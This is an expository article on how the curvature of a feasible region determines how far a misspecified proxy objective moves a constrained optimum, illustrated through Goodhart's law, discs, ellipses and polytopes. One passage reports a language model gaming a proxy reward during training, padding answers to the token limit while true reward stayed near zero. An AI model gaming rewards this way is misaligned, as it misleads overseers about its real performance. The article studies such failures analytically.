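# How boundary curvature governs the displacement of constrained optima under a misspecified objective

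## Proxy, goal and feasible region

Constrained optimisation is the task of finding the best option among those that a set of limits allows. People often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they give the optimiser a proxy that points in a slightly wrong direction. The optimiser then finds the best option according to the proxy. How far that option is from the one they wanted depends on how wrong the proxy is and on the shape of the limits. An error of a few degrees may move the choice only slightly when the set of allowed options is round, but all the way across the set when it has flat sides.

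An example comes from the comments under *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone wants to choose two numbers, x and y, with the largest possible sum, but x² + y² may not exceed 2. The allowed points form a disc of radius √2, and the best is (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Suppose y is hard to measure, so they maximise x alone. They then choose (√2, 0), and the sum drops to about 1.41.

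The commenter who proposed the example used only the circle x² + y² = 2. A reply suggested filling it in, because on the bare circle it is unclear why anybody would have thought x a good proxy. With the inside included, x looks fine: hold y still, and every unit added to x adds a unit to the sum. Start at (0, 1) and push x upwards. The sum climbs from 1 to 2, and at (1, 1) the path hits the edge. From there x can grow only if y shrinks, and the path slides down the arc to (√2, 0) while the sum falls. (The edge does not mislead everywhere. A path that starts at the bottom of the disc and follows the edge round to the same end point raises x and the sum together.)

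*Constructing Goodhart* asked for a model in which optimising something close to what one wants gives a worse result than not optimising at all. Such a model is hard to construct because, if the proxy is just the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal on average. Whether the disc qualifies depends on the starting point. It doesn't qualify from the centre, where maximising x raises the sum from 0 to 1.41. But the post argues that real systems rarely start near the centre, because people have already made the improvements that require no trade-off. They start from a Pareto optimum, a point where one thing can improve only if another gets worse. On the disc, these points form the arc from (0, √2) to (√2, 0). The sum is 1.41 at both ends of the arc and higher everywhere in between, so maximising x from any point strictly between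 the ends gives a lower sum than staying there.

The post's example is the old story of the Soviet nail factory whose managers were judged on the number of nails and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Let x be the number of nails and y their size. If a factory starts by making a few superb nails, pushing for more nails improves the outcome at first, but pushing beyond the best point loses that improvement.

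### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, as the first reference to the law. The idea has since spread far beyond monetary policy. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post by the AI alignment theorist Scott Garrabrant that the EA Forum's entry on the law dates to 30 December 2017, distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later gave a more formal account.

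Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so the highest-scoring options include lucky ones as well as good ones. Causal failure occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, such as a teacher who improves test results by altering the marks. Adversarial failure occurs when another party exploits the proxy for its own aims. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

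Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal type can arise. The proxy may be a simplification that is accurate only near the data it was based on, such as a low-order polynomial whose missing terms are small in the observed range and large outside it. Or the relationship itself may change at some threshold. Wind speed depends on height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it, so even a rule that fits well near the ground fails higher up.

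The disc is a slightly awkward fit for this scheme. The same formula links x to x + y at every point, and the proxy does not get worse towards the edge. The edge only limits which moves are possible. Still, the disc isolates one ingredient of extremal failure, the distance that a wrong direction moves the optimum. If the optimum moves far enough, it can reach a region where a fitted proxy no longer works.

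Optimisers do reach such edges. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model through training on legal reasoning with a proxy reward. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. The model's answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the token limit, the greatest length the set-up allowed. The mismatch was gross, since proxy gains had almost no statistical connection with true gains. Cases in which the proxy is nearly right are harder to judge.

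### Angle, displacement and loss

The feasible region K is the set of options that the constraints allow. Each option is a point z with one coordinate per attribute. K is closed and bounded, which guarantees that a best option exists. In the basic case K is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

The goal is the objective we want maximised, and the proxy is the objective the optimiser actually maximises. In the basic case both are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of the coordinates. The weights form the objective's gradient, which points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. We write g for the goal's gradient and p for the proxy's. On the disc, g = (1, 1) and p = (1, 0).

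A linear goal with a non-zero gradient g never has its maximum in the interior of K, because from any interior point a small enough step of length ε along g stays within K and raises the goal by ε times the length of g. The optimum must therefore lie on the boundary, which is why the boundary's shape matters so much. If a non-linear goal has its maximum inside K, the constraints do not bind and the boundary's shape does not affect the optimum. Where they do bind, the linear case is a fair guide, since a smooth goal is nearly linear over short distances.

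Three quantities now need separate names, because they are easy to run together:

- The **angle** θ between g and p measures how wrong the proxy is. Its cosine is g·p divided by the product of the two lengths.
- The **displacement** is the straight-line distance between the goal's optimum and the proxy's optimum.
- The **loss** is the goal value given up: the goal at its own optimum minus the goal at the proxy's optimum.

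The angle depends only on the two objectives. Displacement also depends on the region, and loss depends on the objectives, the region and the units of the goal. A few variations on the disc illustrate these differences.

| Region | Goal | Proxy | Angle | Displacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disc of radius √2 | x + y | x | 45° | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| disc of radius 2√2 | x + y | x | 45° | 2.16 | 1.17 |
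| disc of radius √2 | 10x + 10y | x | 45° | 1.08 | 5.86 |
| disc of radius √2 | x + y | x + 0.9y | 3° | 0.07 | 0.003 |

In the last row, the proxy includes y but undervalues it by a tenth, which is the kind of error a careful designer makes. The angle also has a statistical meaning. If options scatter evenly in all directions around a centre, the correlation between their goal values and their proxy values is exactly cos θ. This correlation is 0.71 for the proxy x and 0.999 for x + 0.9y. On a disc, a correlation of 0.999 leads to an almost perfect choice. On other regions, the same three-degree error can leave the optimum exactly where it was or move it to the far end of a long flat side.

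The same geometry applies with more attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and a cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. If it is the plain sum of those two, the problem is the disc example in four dimensions, with radius 10. The goal's optimum has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The proxy's optimum has 7.07 of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.14. The angle is again 45°, the displacement is 7.65 and the loss is 5.86.

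Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, if optimisation of an incomplete proxy settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lowest permitted value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute, and score higher. (On the full disc, y stops at zero instead of its minimum because negative values of y use up room too.) *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite-dimensional evaluation must under-invest in the dimensions of quality that the evaluation leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources, which builds in trade-offs. The theorem is much less applicable where good attributes come bundled together, so that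 more of one is hard to get without more of another.

### Normal cones

The objectives for which a given boundary point is best form that point's normal cone. *Cones and Duality* (Vinzant, 2019) defines the normal cone at a point v of a convex set as the set of all linear objectives whose value at v is at least as high as at any other point in the set. It is a cone because multiplying all the weights of an objective by the same positive number does not change which points maximize it.

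The normal cone at a point can be drawn as a set of arrows from that point, one for each direction in the cone. Farina (2025), in *More on normal cones, and a first taste of duality*, goes through the cases for regions with straight sides. At an interior point there are no arrows, because the cone contains only the zero objective. Every point on a side of a square, except the corners, has the same single arrow, which points outward at right angles to the side. At a corner the arrows fill a wedge. For example, at the corner (1, 1) of the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1, the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 both bind, with outward arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The wedge consists of all combinations of those two arrows with non-negative weights, which span a quarter-turn of directions.

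Each point on the disc's smooth edge has one arrow, as on the square's side, but no two of the disc's arrows point in the same direction. For example, the arrows at points near (1, 1) lean slightly to the left or right of the arrow at (1, 1).

A point z is optimal for g exactly when g lies in the normal cone at z. Misspecification changes the objective's direction from g to p, and the displacement is the distance between the point whose normal cone contains g and the point whose normal cone contains p. On the disc, any change in direction moves the optimum, and for small angles the distance is proportional to the angle between g and p. On the square, the normal cones at the four corners together cover every direction. The optimum stays at a corner while the objective's direction remains in that corner's cone, and jumps the length of a side when the direction crosses into the next cone.

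On the square, the original goal x + y points down the middle of the wedge at (1, 1), so (1, 1) is its optimum, as on the disc. The original proxy x points along the line separating two wedges, so every point on the square's right-hand side maximises it. The displacement and the loss can each be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the optimiser breaks the tie.

### The support function

The same information fits into a single function. The support function h assigns to each objective u the best value that u reaches anywhere in the region:

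h(u) = the maximum of u·z over all z in K.

For the disc, h(u) is √2 times the length of u, so it is 2 for the goal (1, 1) and about 1.41 for the proxy (1, 0).

h is useful because its gradient is the optimum itself. For the disc, the gradient is √2 times u divided by the length of u, which gives (1, 1) at u = (1, 1) and (√2, 0) at u = (1, 0). *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (Huang, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017), a paper on learning from repeated decisions, states the general result as Proposition 2.1: h is differentiable at u exactly when u has a unique optimum, and its gradient there is that optimum.

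Let z be the unique optimum for u, and change the weights by a small amount v. Since z is still available, the new best value h(u + v) is at least (u + v)·z = h(u) + v·z. Let z′ be an optimum for the new weights. The new best value is then u·z′ + v·z′, which is at most h(u) + v·z′ because u·z′ cannot exceed h(u). The change in h therefore lies between v·z and v·z′. As v shrinks, z′ approaches z because z is the unique optimum for u, so the gap between the bounds shrinks faster than v. To first order, h changes by v·z, so z is the gradient of h at u.

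If the weight on one attribute rises slightly, the best attainable value rises by that increase times the amount of the attribute in the original optimum, plus only a second-order gain from re-optimising.

Where there is a tie, h has a kink. For the square, h(u) is the sum of the positive parts of the two weights. At u = (1, 0), the slope of h in the direction of the second weight changes from 0 to 1 as that weight increases through zero. These two slopes are the values of y at the ends of the tied side.

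When the optima are unique, h determines both the displacement and the loss caused by a wrong proxy. The displacement is the distance between ∇h(g) and ∇h(p), which are the optima of the goal and the proxy. The loss is h(g) minus g·∇h(p), which is the height at g of the graph of h above its tangent plane at p. Huang and colleagues use the same quantity, under the name Bregman divergence, to account for a learner's accumulated losses.

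We still need to know how fast the gradient of h moves as the direction turns. In the plane, for directions of length one, this speed is the boundary's radius of curvature, which is the distance travelled along the boundary per radian of turn in its normal. The radius of curvature is √2 everywhere on the disc, zero at a corner, and infinite along a flat side.

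## Strongly convex boundaries, where the shift is proportional to the angle

The inverse of the radius of curvature r is the curvature, dφ/ds: the small angle dφ through which the outward normal turns, divided by the short distance ds travelled along the edge. (Textbooks more often define curvature by how fast the tangent turns, but the tangent and the normal stay at right angles, so both turn at the same rate.)

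An objective points along the boundary's normal at its optimum, so turning the objective by a small angle dφ moves the optimum a distance r dφ along the boundary, where r is the local radius of curvature. A one-degree turn (0.0175 radians) moves the optimum by 0.087 on a circle of radius 5 and by 8.7 on a circle of radius 500.

The support function gives r directly. Write H(φ) for its value at the objective of length one that points at angle φ. Let n be the objective's direction and t the direction a quarter-turn further on. The optimum z has component H along n. Its component along t is the derivative H′, because the gradient of the support function is the optimum itself. So z = H n + H′ t. As φ increases, n changes at the rate t and t changes at the rate −n. Differentiating z therefore produces two terms in H′ n that cancel, which leaves

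dz/dφ = (H + H″) t.

The optimum moves along the tangent at speed r = H + H″. For a disc of radius R centred at the origin, H is always R, so r = R. Moving the disc adds a term to H that H″ cancels, so the speed does not depend on the region's position.

Over a larger turn θ, the optimum moves along an arc whose length is the integral of r over the turn. The displacement is the straight-line distance between the ends of that arc, so it is never longer than the arc. If r never exceeds R, the displacement is at most Rθ. The same bound holds with any number of attributes, even if the boundary has corners.

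### Principal curvatures

With three or more attributes, the boundary is a surface, and its normal can turn at different rates depending on the direction of travel. Halfway along a rugby ball, the surface bends tightly around the waist and gently from end to end.

To measure this, take the plane that touches the surface at a point z. Move a short distance s from z within that plane, in some direction, and note how far the surface lies below the plane there. To second order the depth is ½κs², where κ is the curvature in that direction. A suitable choice of perpendicular axes in the plane always splits the depth into one term per axis:

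depth ≈ ½(κ₁s₁² + κ₂s₂² + …).

The numbers κ₁, κ₂ and so on are the principal curvatures at z. There is one fewer of them than there are attributes.

Huang and colleagues describe the same numbers through the Gauss map, which assigns each boundary point its unit outward normal. The principal curvatures are the rates at which this normal turns along each of the chosen axes. Finding an optimum reverses the map, going from a direction to a point. So if the objective turns by small amounts dφ₁ and dφ₂ towards the first and second axes, the optimum moves by dφ₁/κ₁ along the first and dφ₂/κ₂ along the second. The total shift is at most the total turn divided by the smallest principal curvature, with equality when the objective turns entirely in the least curved direction.

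Most errors point between the principal directions, and the optimum then usually moves mainly in the least curved one. Suppose the principal curvatures at the optimum are 0.01 and 1, and a one-degree error has equal components in the two directions. To first order, the optimum moves 1.23 in the nearly flat direction and 0.012 in the curved one.

### Strongly convex regions

A bound on displacement that holds for every goal needs a minimum amount of curvature everywhere on the boundary. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, use a definition that requires no derivatives. For a positive number μ, the region K is μ-strongly convex if, for any two points x and y in K and any λ between 0 and 1, K contains the whole ball with

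centre λx + (1 − λ)y and radius (μ/2) λ(1 − λ) ‖x − y‖².

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. Ordinary convexity requires only that K contain the centre of this ball. At the midpoint, where λ = 1/2, the required radius is μ‖x − y‖²/8.

A disc of radius 5 satisfies the definition with μ = 0.2. A chord of length 6 has its midpoint 4 from the centre, so 1 from the edge, while the definition requires a clearance of 0.9. For a chord of length 1, the clearance is 0.02506 and the requirement is 0.025. The clearance barely exceeds the requirement for short chords, so no larger μ works. In general, a ball of radius R is strongly convex with μ = 1/R. A square fails for every positive μ, because if x and y lie on the same side, their midpoint is on the edge and any ball around it extends outside the square.

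For regions with a smooth boundary (one that can be differentiated twice), Huang and colleagues prove in Proposition A.1 that three conditions are equivalent:

- Every principal curvature is at least μ at every boundary point.
- K is the intersection of balls of radius 1/μ, one of which touches K at each boundary point.
- K is μ-strongly convex.

The third condition implies the first. Take two boundary points at distance s on opposite sides of z along some tangent direction, at depths f(s) and f(−s) below the tangent plane. Their midpoint has depth (f(s) + f(−s))/2. The two points are at least 2s apart, so K contains a ball around the midpoint with radius at least μs²/2. Since K lies below the tangent plane, the ball cannot rise above it, so the midpoint's depth is at least the ball's radius. Hence f(s) + f(−s) ≥ μs². Dividing by s² and letting s shrink to zero shows that the curvature in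 that direction is at least μ.

To get from the first condition to the second, Huang and colleagues use a known theorem of convex geometry. A body that curves everywhere at least as sharply as a ball of radius 1/μ fits inside such a ball, which can be placed to touch the body at any chosen boundary point. The third condition then follows from the second. Let w be a point on the segment between x and y, and let q be the boundary point of K nearest to w. The ball of radius 1/μ that encloses K and touches it at q is μ-strongly convex, so it contains the small ball around w that the definition requires. The small ball's radius therefore cannot exceed the distance from w to q. Since no boundary point of K is nearer to w than q, the small ball also lies inside K.

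The description by balls also covers regions with corners. The overlap of two discs of radius 5 is a lens with two sharp tips, and it is strongly convex with μ = 0.2. As long as the objective's direction stays inside the normal cone of a tip, the optimum does not move. Strong convexity therefore gives an upper bound on the displacement but no positive lower bound.

A set can have an enclosing ball of the right size at each boundary point without being strongly convex. *New Characterizations of Strong Convexity* (2025) gives the unit circle as a counterexample. The unit disc encloses the circle and touches it at every point, but the circle is not convex. Requiring the set to have an interior removes the problem.

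Whether a constraint curves the region often depends on whether it limits a total or each item separately. Levitin and Polyak (1966), in *Constrained Minimization Methods*, studied the control of a system over time, where each option is a whole schedule of control settings. A cap on the total energy used over the run, the sum of the squared settings, makes the set of schedules strongly convex, but separate caps on the setting at each moment do not. The cap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender also limits a total, and gives μ = 0.1.

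### The displacement bound

El Balghiti and colleagues study planners who predict the costs of a problem and then choose the option that is cheapest according to the prediction. A navigation program, for example, predicts travel times from the weather and the time of day, then picks a route. Their Theorem 3 limits how far the choice moves when the prediction changes. They minimise costs, but reversing the signs turns this into maximisation. Write z_g for the goal's optimum, z_p for the proxy's optimum and d for the displacement between them. If K is μ-strongly convex and neither gradient is zero, then

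d ≤ ‖g − p‖ / (μ · min(‖g‖, ‖p‖)).

The proof has two steps. The first shows that every point of K other than the optimum is worse by a definite amount. Let z be optimal for an objective u, and let w be any other point of K. Then

u·(z − w) ≥ (μ/2) ‖u‖ ‖z − w‖².

To see why, go a fraction λ of the way from z to w. By strong convexity, K contains a ball of radius (μ/2)λ(1 − λ)‖z − w‖² around the point reached. The ball's furthest point in the direction u has the value

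u·z − λ u·(z − w) + (μ/2) λ(1 − λ) ‖u‖ ‖z − w‖².

That value cannot exceed u·z, because z is optimal and the ball lies in K. Cancel u·z, divide by λ and let λ shrink to zero, and the inequality follows. (It also implies that the optimum is unique whenever u is not zero.)

The second step applies the inequality to the goal and to the proxy:

g·(z_g − z_p) ≥ (μ/2) ‖g‖ d²

p·(z_p − z_g) ≥ (μ/2) ‖p‖ d²

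Adding the two lines gives

(g − p)·(z_g − z_p) ≥ (μ/2) (‖g‖ + ‖p‖) d².

The left side is at most ‖g − p‖ d, since the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. If d is zero there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, dividing by d gives

d ≤ 2‖g − p‖ / (μ(‖g‖ + ‖p‖)).

The sum of the two lengths is at least twice the smaller one, and substituting this gives the theorem. The bound before the substitution is slightly sharper and appears as Lemma 4 in Mhammedi's *Exploiting the Curvature of Feasible Sets for Faster Projection-Free Online Learning* (2022).

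Both bounds use the raw weights, but the optimum depends only on an objective's direction. We can therefore rescale g and p to length one before applying either of them. Two arrows of length one at an angle θ have tips 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so

d ≤ (2/μ) sin(θ/2) ≤ θ/μ,

with θ in radians. This is the sense in which the shift is at most proportional to the angle.

The disc attains this bound at every angle. On a disc of radius R, the optimum for any objective lies at distance R from the centre in the objective's direction. The two optima are therefore the ends of two radii at an angle θ, which are 2R sin(θ/2) apart. Since μ = 1/R, this distance equals the bound, so no smaller bound can hold for all strongly convex regions with the same μ. For example, the recommender's displacement of 7.65 is this distance for R = 10 and θ = 45°.

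Rescaling matters when the gradients differ in length. With the goal x + y and the proxy x on the disc of radius √2, the displacement is 1.08. El Balghiti and colleagues' formula gives 1.41 on the raw weights, and Mhammedi's gives 1.17. After rescaling, both give 1.08. The raw form is still useful to someone who knows the likely error in each predicted cost but not the resulting angle.

Levitin and Polyak defined strongly convex sets in 1966, long before the idea was used in machine learning. Their definition requires the set to contain a ball around the midpoint of any two of its points, with a radius proportional to the squared distance between them. They also proved a version of the first step above. If the gradient of a convex cost function is never zero on such a set, the cost rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from the optimum. They wanted to show that a sequence of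 options whose costs approach the minimum must also approach the best option. El Balghiti and colleagues give the constant explicitly and believed their form of the inequality was new.

Mhammedi cites Vial (1982), Polovinkin (1996) and a 2018 paper by Abernethy and colleagues for the bound on displacement. Polovinkin defined a strongly convex set as an intersection of balls of equal radius. Molinaro (2020) remarks in *Curvature of Feasible Sets in Offline and Online Optimization* that researchers have rediscovered the bound several times.

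Much of the later interest came from the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a curved function by repeatedly solving a linear problem over the region and stepping towards its solution. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) traces this work from Levitin and Polyak through Demyanov and Rubinov (1970) and Dunn (1979) to Garber and Hazan (2015), who showed that the method converges faster on strongly convex regions.

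### A disc and an ellipse

In this example, the feasible set is a disc of radius 5 centred at the origin, the goal is g = (0.01, 1) and the proxy is p = (−0.01, 1). The proxy has the wrong sign on the first attribute, but that attribute has only a hundredth of the weight of the second, so the angle between g and p is just 0.02 radians (1.15°). The optima are (0.05, 4.9998) for the goal and (−0.05, 4.9998) for the proxy, a displacement of 0.10. With ‖g − p‖ = 0.02, μ = 0.2 and both gradients of length almost exactly one, the theorem also gives 0.02/0.2 = 0.10.

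On the disc, the result would be the same whichever way the goal pointed. An ellipse that reaches from −10 to 10 in x and from −1 to 1 in y has the support function H = √(100 cos²φ + sin²φ) for directions of length one, and the formula r = H + H″ gives a radius of curvature of 100/H³. The radius is therefore 100 at (0, 1), the end of the short axis, where H is 1, and 0.1 at (10, 0), the end of the long axis, where H is 10.

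If the goal is y alone, its optimum is (0, 1). A one-degree error adds a weight of about 0.0175 on x and moves the optimum by 1.72. If the goal is x alone, its optimum is (10, 0), and a one-degree error moves it by 0.0017. The same error on the same region produces shifts that differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

The trade-offs explain this result. At the proxy's optimum near (0, 1), y is 1.5% lower and x is 1.72 units higher than at (0, 1), so even a tiny weight on x makes the exchange worthwhile. Near (10, 0), y can increase very little before x falls noticeably.

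The ellipse is strongly convex too. Huang and colleagues' formula for ellipsoids gives its smallest curvature as 0.01, so the theorem applies with μ = 0.01. The table compares the resulting bound with the actual displacements.

| Turn of the objective | Displacement from (0, 1) | Displacement from (10, 0) | Bound with μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.17 | 0.00017 | 0.17 |
| 1° | 1.72 | 0.0017 | 1.75 |
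| 10° | 8.71 | 0.018 | 17.4 |
| 45° | 9.99 | 0.11 | 76.5 |

For small turns from (0, 1), the bound is nearly exact. For larger turns it is too large, because the optimum soon leaves the flattest part of the edge. After a turn of 10°, the radius of curvature at the optimum drops from 100 to 12.6. At 45° the bound is 76.5, although no two points of the ellipse are more than 20 apart. From (10, 0), the bound is about a thousand times too large even for small turns.

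A single μ describes the flattest place on the boundary, which may be far from the optimum. *Spherically Supported Sets with Variable Radii* (2026) shows that letting the radius of the enclosing ball vary from point to point can describe a region's shape strictly more sharply than a single radius. On the ellipse, the smallest ball that contains the region and touches it at (10, 0) has radius 10. Repeating the proof with that radius near (10, 0) lowers the bound for a one-degree turn from 1.75 to about 0.17. This is still a hundred times the true shift, because the ball must also enclose the far end of the ellipse, whereas the true shift depends on the local radius of curvature, which is 0.1.

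The shift caused by a given small error therefore depends on the curvature at the goal's optimum in the direction of the error. A designer who knows only that a proxy is accurate to within one degree and that the region is strongly convex cannot tell how far the optimum will shift. On this ellipse, a one-degree error shifts it very little when the goal is x, but considerably more when the goal is y.

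### Weak gradients

The theorem divides by the length of the shorter gradient, so the bound grows without limit as that length approaches zero. Length matters here because an error of fixed size in the weights turns a short gradient much further than a long one, even though the length of an objective has no effect on its optimum.

On the disc of radius 5, the change from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) moved the optimum by 0.10. If the second weight is also 0.01, the same change to the first weight takes g = (0.01, 0.01) to p = (−0.01, 0.01). The difference ‖g − p‖ is still 0.02, but the angle is now 90° and the displacement is 7.07. The bound still holds, but it is also 7.07 because the gradients have length 0.0141, so it no longer guarantees a small shift.

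Molinaro illustrates the extreme case with the interval from −1 to 1. An objective in one dimension is a single number, and the optimum is 1 if that number is positive and −1 if it is negative. Changing the objective from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore moves the optimum across the entire region. The interval is a one-dimensional ball and so is strongly convex, but curvature cannot prevent this jump, because the support function of every bounded region with more than one point has a kink at zero. When the objective is zero, every point is equally good and there is no unique optimum.

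When the goal is weak, even a large displacement causes little loss. In the example with a displacement of 7.07, the loss is only 0.07. A weak proxy for a strong goal is more dangerous, because small changes in the proxy can then cause large changes in a choice that matters.

El Balghiti and colleagues treat the length of a predicted cost vector as a measure of confidence in the resulting decision. When the prediction is longer than a threshold γ, they count the actual loss. Otherwise they blend in the worst loss possible on the region, with equal weights at length γ/2 and all the weight on the worst case at length zero. The blended figure is never below the actual loss, and it changes at a limited rate as the prediction changes, even near zero, so they can use it to bound how well a prediction model will perform on new cases.

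Other results assume that this problem does not arise. Huang and colleagues require the average of the loss vectors to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Braun and colleagues discuss the same kind of condition for curved objectives, whose gradient varies from point to point. It typically holds when the unconstrained optimum lies outside the region, so that the gradient is nonzero throughout the region. Each Frank–Wolfe step on a strongly convex region then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the optimum.

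On a strongly convex region, a small change in the gradient can move the choice far only when the gradient is near zero. On a flat face of a polyhedral region, the choice can jump even when both gradients are long and nearly parallel. El Balghiti and colleagues leave extending their confidence measure to polyhedral regions as an open problem, because the loss can behave much worse there.

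## Flat faces, where the optimum stays put or jumps

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a box. Caps on weighted sums of the attributes, such as a budget or a limit on working hours, produce such regions. The corners of a polytope are called vertices, and every point in it is a weighted average of them. A linear objective's value at any point is therefore the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. Since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, at least one vertex is optimal for any linear objective.

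The normal cones of a polytope's vertices together make up its normal fan. The cones cover the whole space of objectives, because every objective has an optimal vertex. Two cones overlap only where they share a wall, because an objective in both has two optimal vertices. For a polygon, each wall is a ray perpendicular to an edge.

As on the square, the optimum stays where it is while the objective turns within one cone, and moves the full length of an edge when the objective crosses a wall. When the objective lies on the wall, every point on that edge is optimal.

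*Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (2022) describes the resulting map from objectives to optima as piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero inside the cones and undefined at the walls. The derivative correctly predicts the effect of a small error on the disc, but on a polytope it predicts no effect, even when the objective is about to cross a wall.

The formula r = H + H″ still holds inside the cones. There the optimum is one fixed vertex v, so h(u) = u·v. For objectives of length one, H is then a cosine curve, so H″ = −H and r = 0. At a wall, H′ jumps by the length of the edge. On any region in the plane, a full turn of the objective takes the optimum once round the boundary, so flat sides concentrate the movement at a few directions without adding to the total.

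### A rectangle

The normal fan of the rectangle with corners (±5, ±1) consists of the four quadrants. An objective with two positive weights has its optimum at (5, 1), one with a negative weight on x and a positive weight on y has its optimum at (−5, 1), and so on.

Let the goal be g = (0.01, 1) and the proxy be p = (−0.01, 1), the same pair that shifted the optimum by 0.10 on the disc of radius 5. The angle between them is 1.15°. Because the weight on x changes sign, the optimum here jumps from (5, 1) to (−5, 1), a displacement of 10.

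The next table keeps the same goal and varies the proxy.

| Proxy | Angle to the goal | Proxy's optimum | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 44.4° | (5, 1) | 0 |
| (0.001, 1) | 0.52° | (5, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.57° | the whole top edge | 0 to 10 |
| (−0.001, 1) | 0.63° | (−5, 1) | 10 |
| (−0.01, 1) | 1.15° | (−5, 1) | 10 |
| (−1, 1) | 45.6° | (−5, 1) | 10 |

An error of 44° in one direction leaves the optimum in place, while an error of 0.63° in the other moves it the full length of the rectangle. Once the objective has crossed the wall, a further 45° of error does not move the optimum again.

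The proxy (0, 1) leaves out x, so the result depends on how the optimiser breaks the tie. Exact ties matter in practice because people leave attributes out of objectives, and on a box with sides parallel to the axes, a weight of exactly zero always puts the objective on a wall. Randomly drawn weights would practically never do so, since the optimum over a polytope is unique for almost every objective, as *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) points out.

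The rectangle also shows why no bound proportional to the angle can hold on a polytope. If we replace 0.01 with a smaller positive number ε, the goal becomes (ε, 1) and the proxy becomes (−ε, 1). The angle between them shrinks to about 2ε radians, but the optimum still jumps by 10, so the ratio of displacement to angle grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Suppose the goal is instead (1, 1), which points at 45°. Its optimum is again (5, 1). Turning the goal by 1.15° either way gives roughly (0.96, 1) or (1, 0.96). Both weights stay positive, so the optimum does not move. On the disc of radius 5, either turn would shift the optimum by 0.10, so the flat-sided region is safer for this goal.

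With more attributes, a small turn of the objective can move the optimum further than one edge. Consider a box that runs from −5 to 5 in x and y, and from −1 to 1 in a third attribute. Let the goal be (0.01, 0.01, 1) and the proxy (−0.01, −0.01, 1), which are 1.62° apart. The line from goal to proxy passes through (0, 0, 1), where four cones meet and the entire top face is optimal. The optimum jumps from one corner of that face to the opposite corner, a distance of 14.1.

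Measures of overall accuracy can miss this. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The best choice changes only where the second cost crosses 1, at about x = 1. The least-squares line through the data explains much more of the variation in cost than a rival line, but it puts the switch at x = 4, which leads to the wrong route when x is between 1 and 4. The rival line fits the costs poorly but puts the switch in the right place, so the resulting choices are nearly optimal.

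### The vertex margin

Whether an error in the objective moves the optimum depends on the error's direction and on the vertex margin, which is the smallest angle through which the objective must turn before a different vertex becomes optimal. The margin can be calculated from the slopes of the edges at the optimum.

Scale the goal g to length one, and let v be its optimum. Walk to v along one of the edges that lead there, and let s be the goal's gain per unit of length. If α is the angle between g and the direction of the walk, then s = cos α. The vertex v stays optimal as long as no edge leads downhill to it, which means that the objective makes an angle of at most 90° with every such walk. For this edge, the objective can turn by 90° − α before that fails, and the sine of 90° − α is cos α, which is s. The edge with the smallest slope gives way first, so

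sin(margin) = the smallest gain per unit length along any edge leading to v.

The goal (0.01, 1) has length one to within a hundredth of a percent, so it needs no scaling. Along the rectangle's top edge, from (−5, 1) to (5, 1), the goal rises by 0.1 over a length of 10, a slope of 0.01. Along the right-hand edge it rises by 2 over a length of 2, a slope of 1. The smaller slope is 0.01, so the margin is 0.57°. For the goal (1, 1), scaled to length one, both slopes are 0.71 and the margin is 45°.

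The margin depends on the directions of the edges, while the size of the jump depends on their lengths. If we stretch the rectangle until it runs from −500 to 500 in x, the goal (0.01, 1) still has a margin of 0.57°, but the jump is now 1,000.

The test would be less useful if it had to compare v with every other vertex. A cube in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 vertices, but only 20 edges meet at each. Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that the edges at the optimum are enough. Seen from v, the whole polytope lies inside the cone that these edges span. We can therefore get from v to any other point w by moving some distance parallel to each edge, always away from v. If m is the smallest slope, the goal falls by at least m for every unit of this route. The route is at least as long as the straight line from v to w, so

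g·(v − w) ≥ m ‖v − w‖.

On a strongly convex region, the corresponding inequality has the square of the distance on the right. This square is tiny near the optimum, so a very small error is enough to make some nearby point better. On a polytope with a unique optimum, the goal falls in proportion to the distance. If a proxy of length one has weights that differ from the goal's by a vector shorter than m, the error is too small to offset this fall at any distance, so the optimum stays at v.

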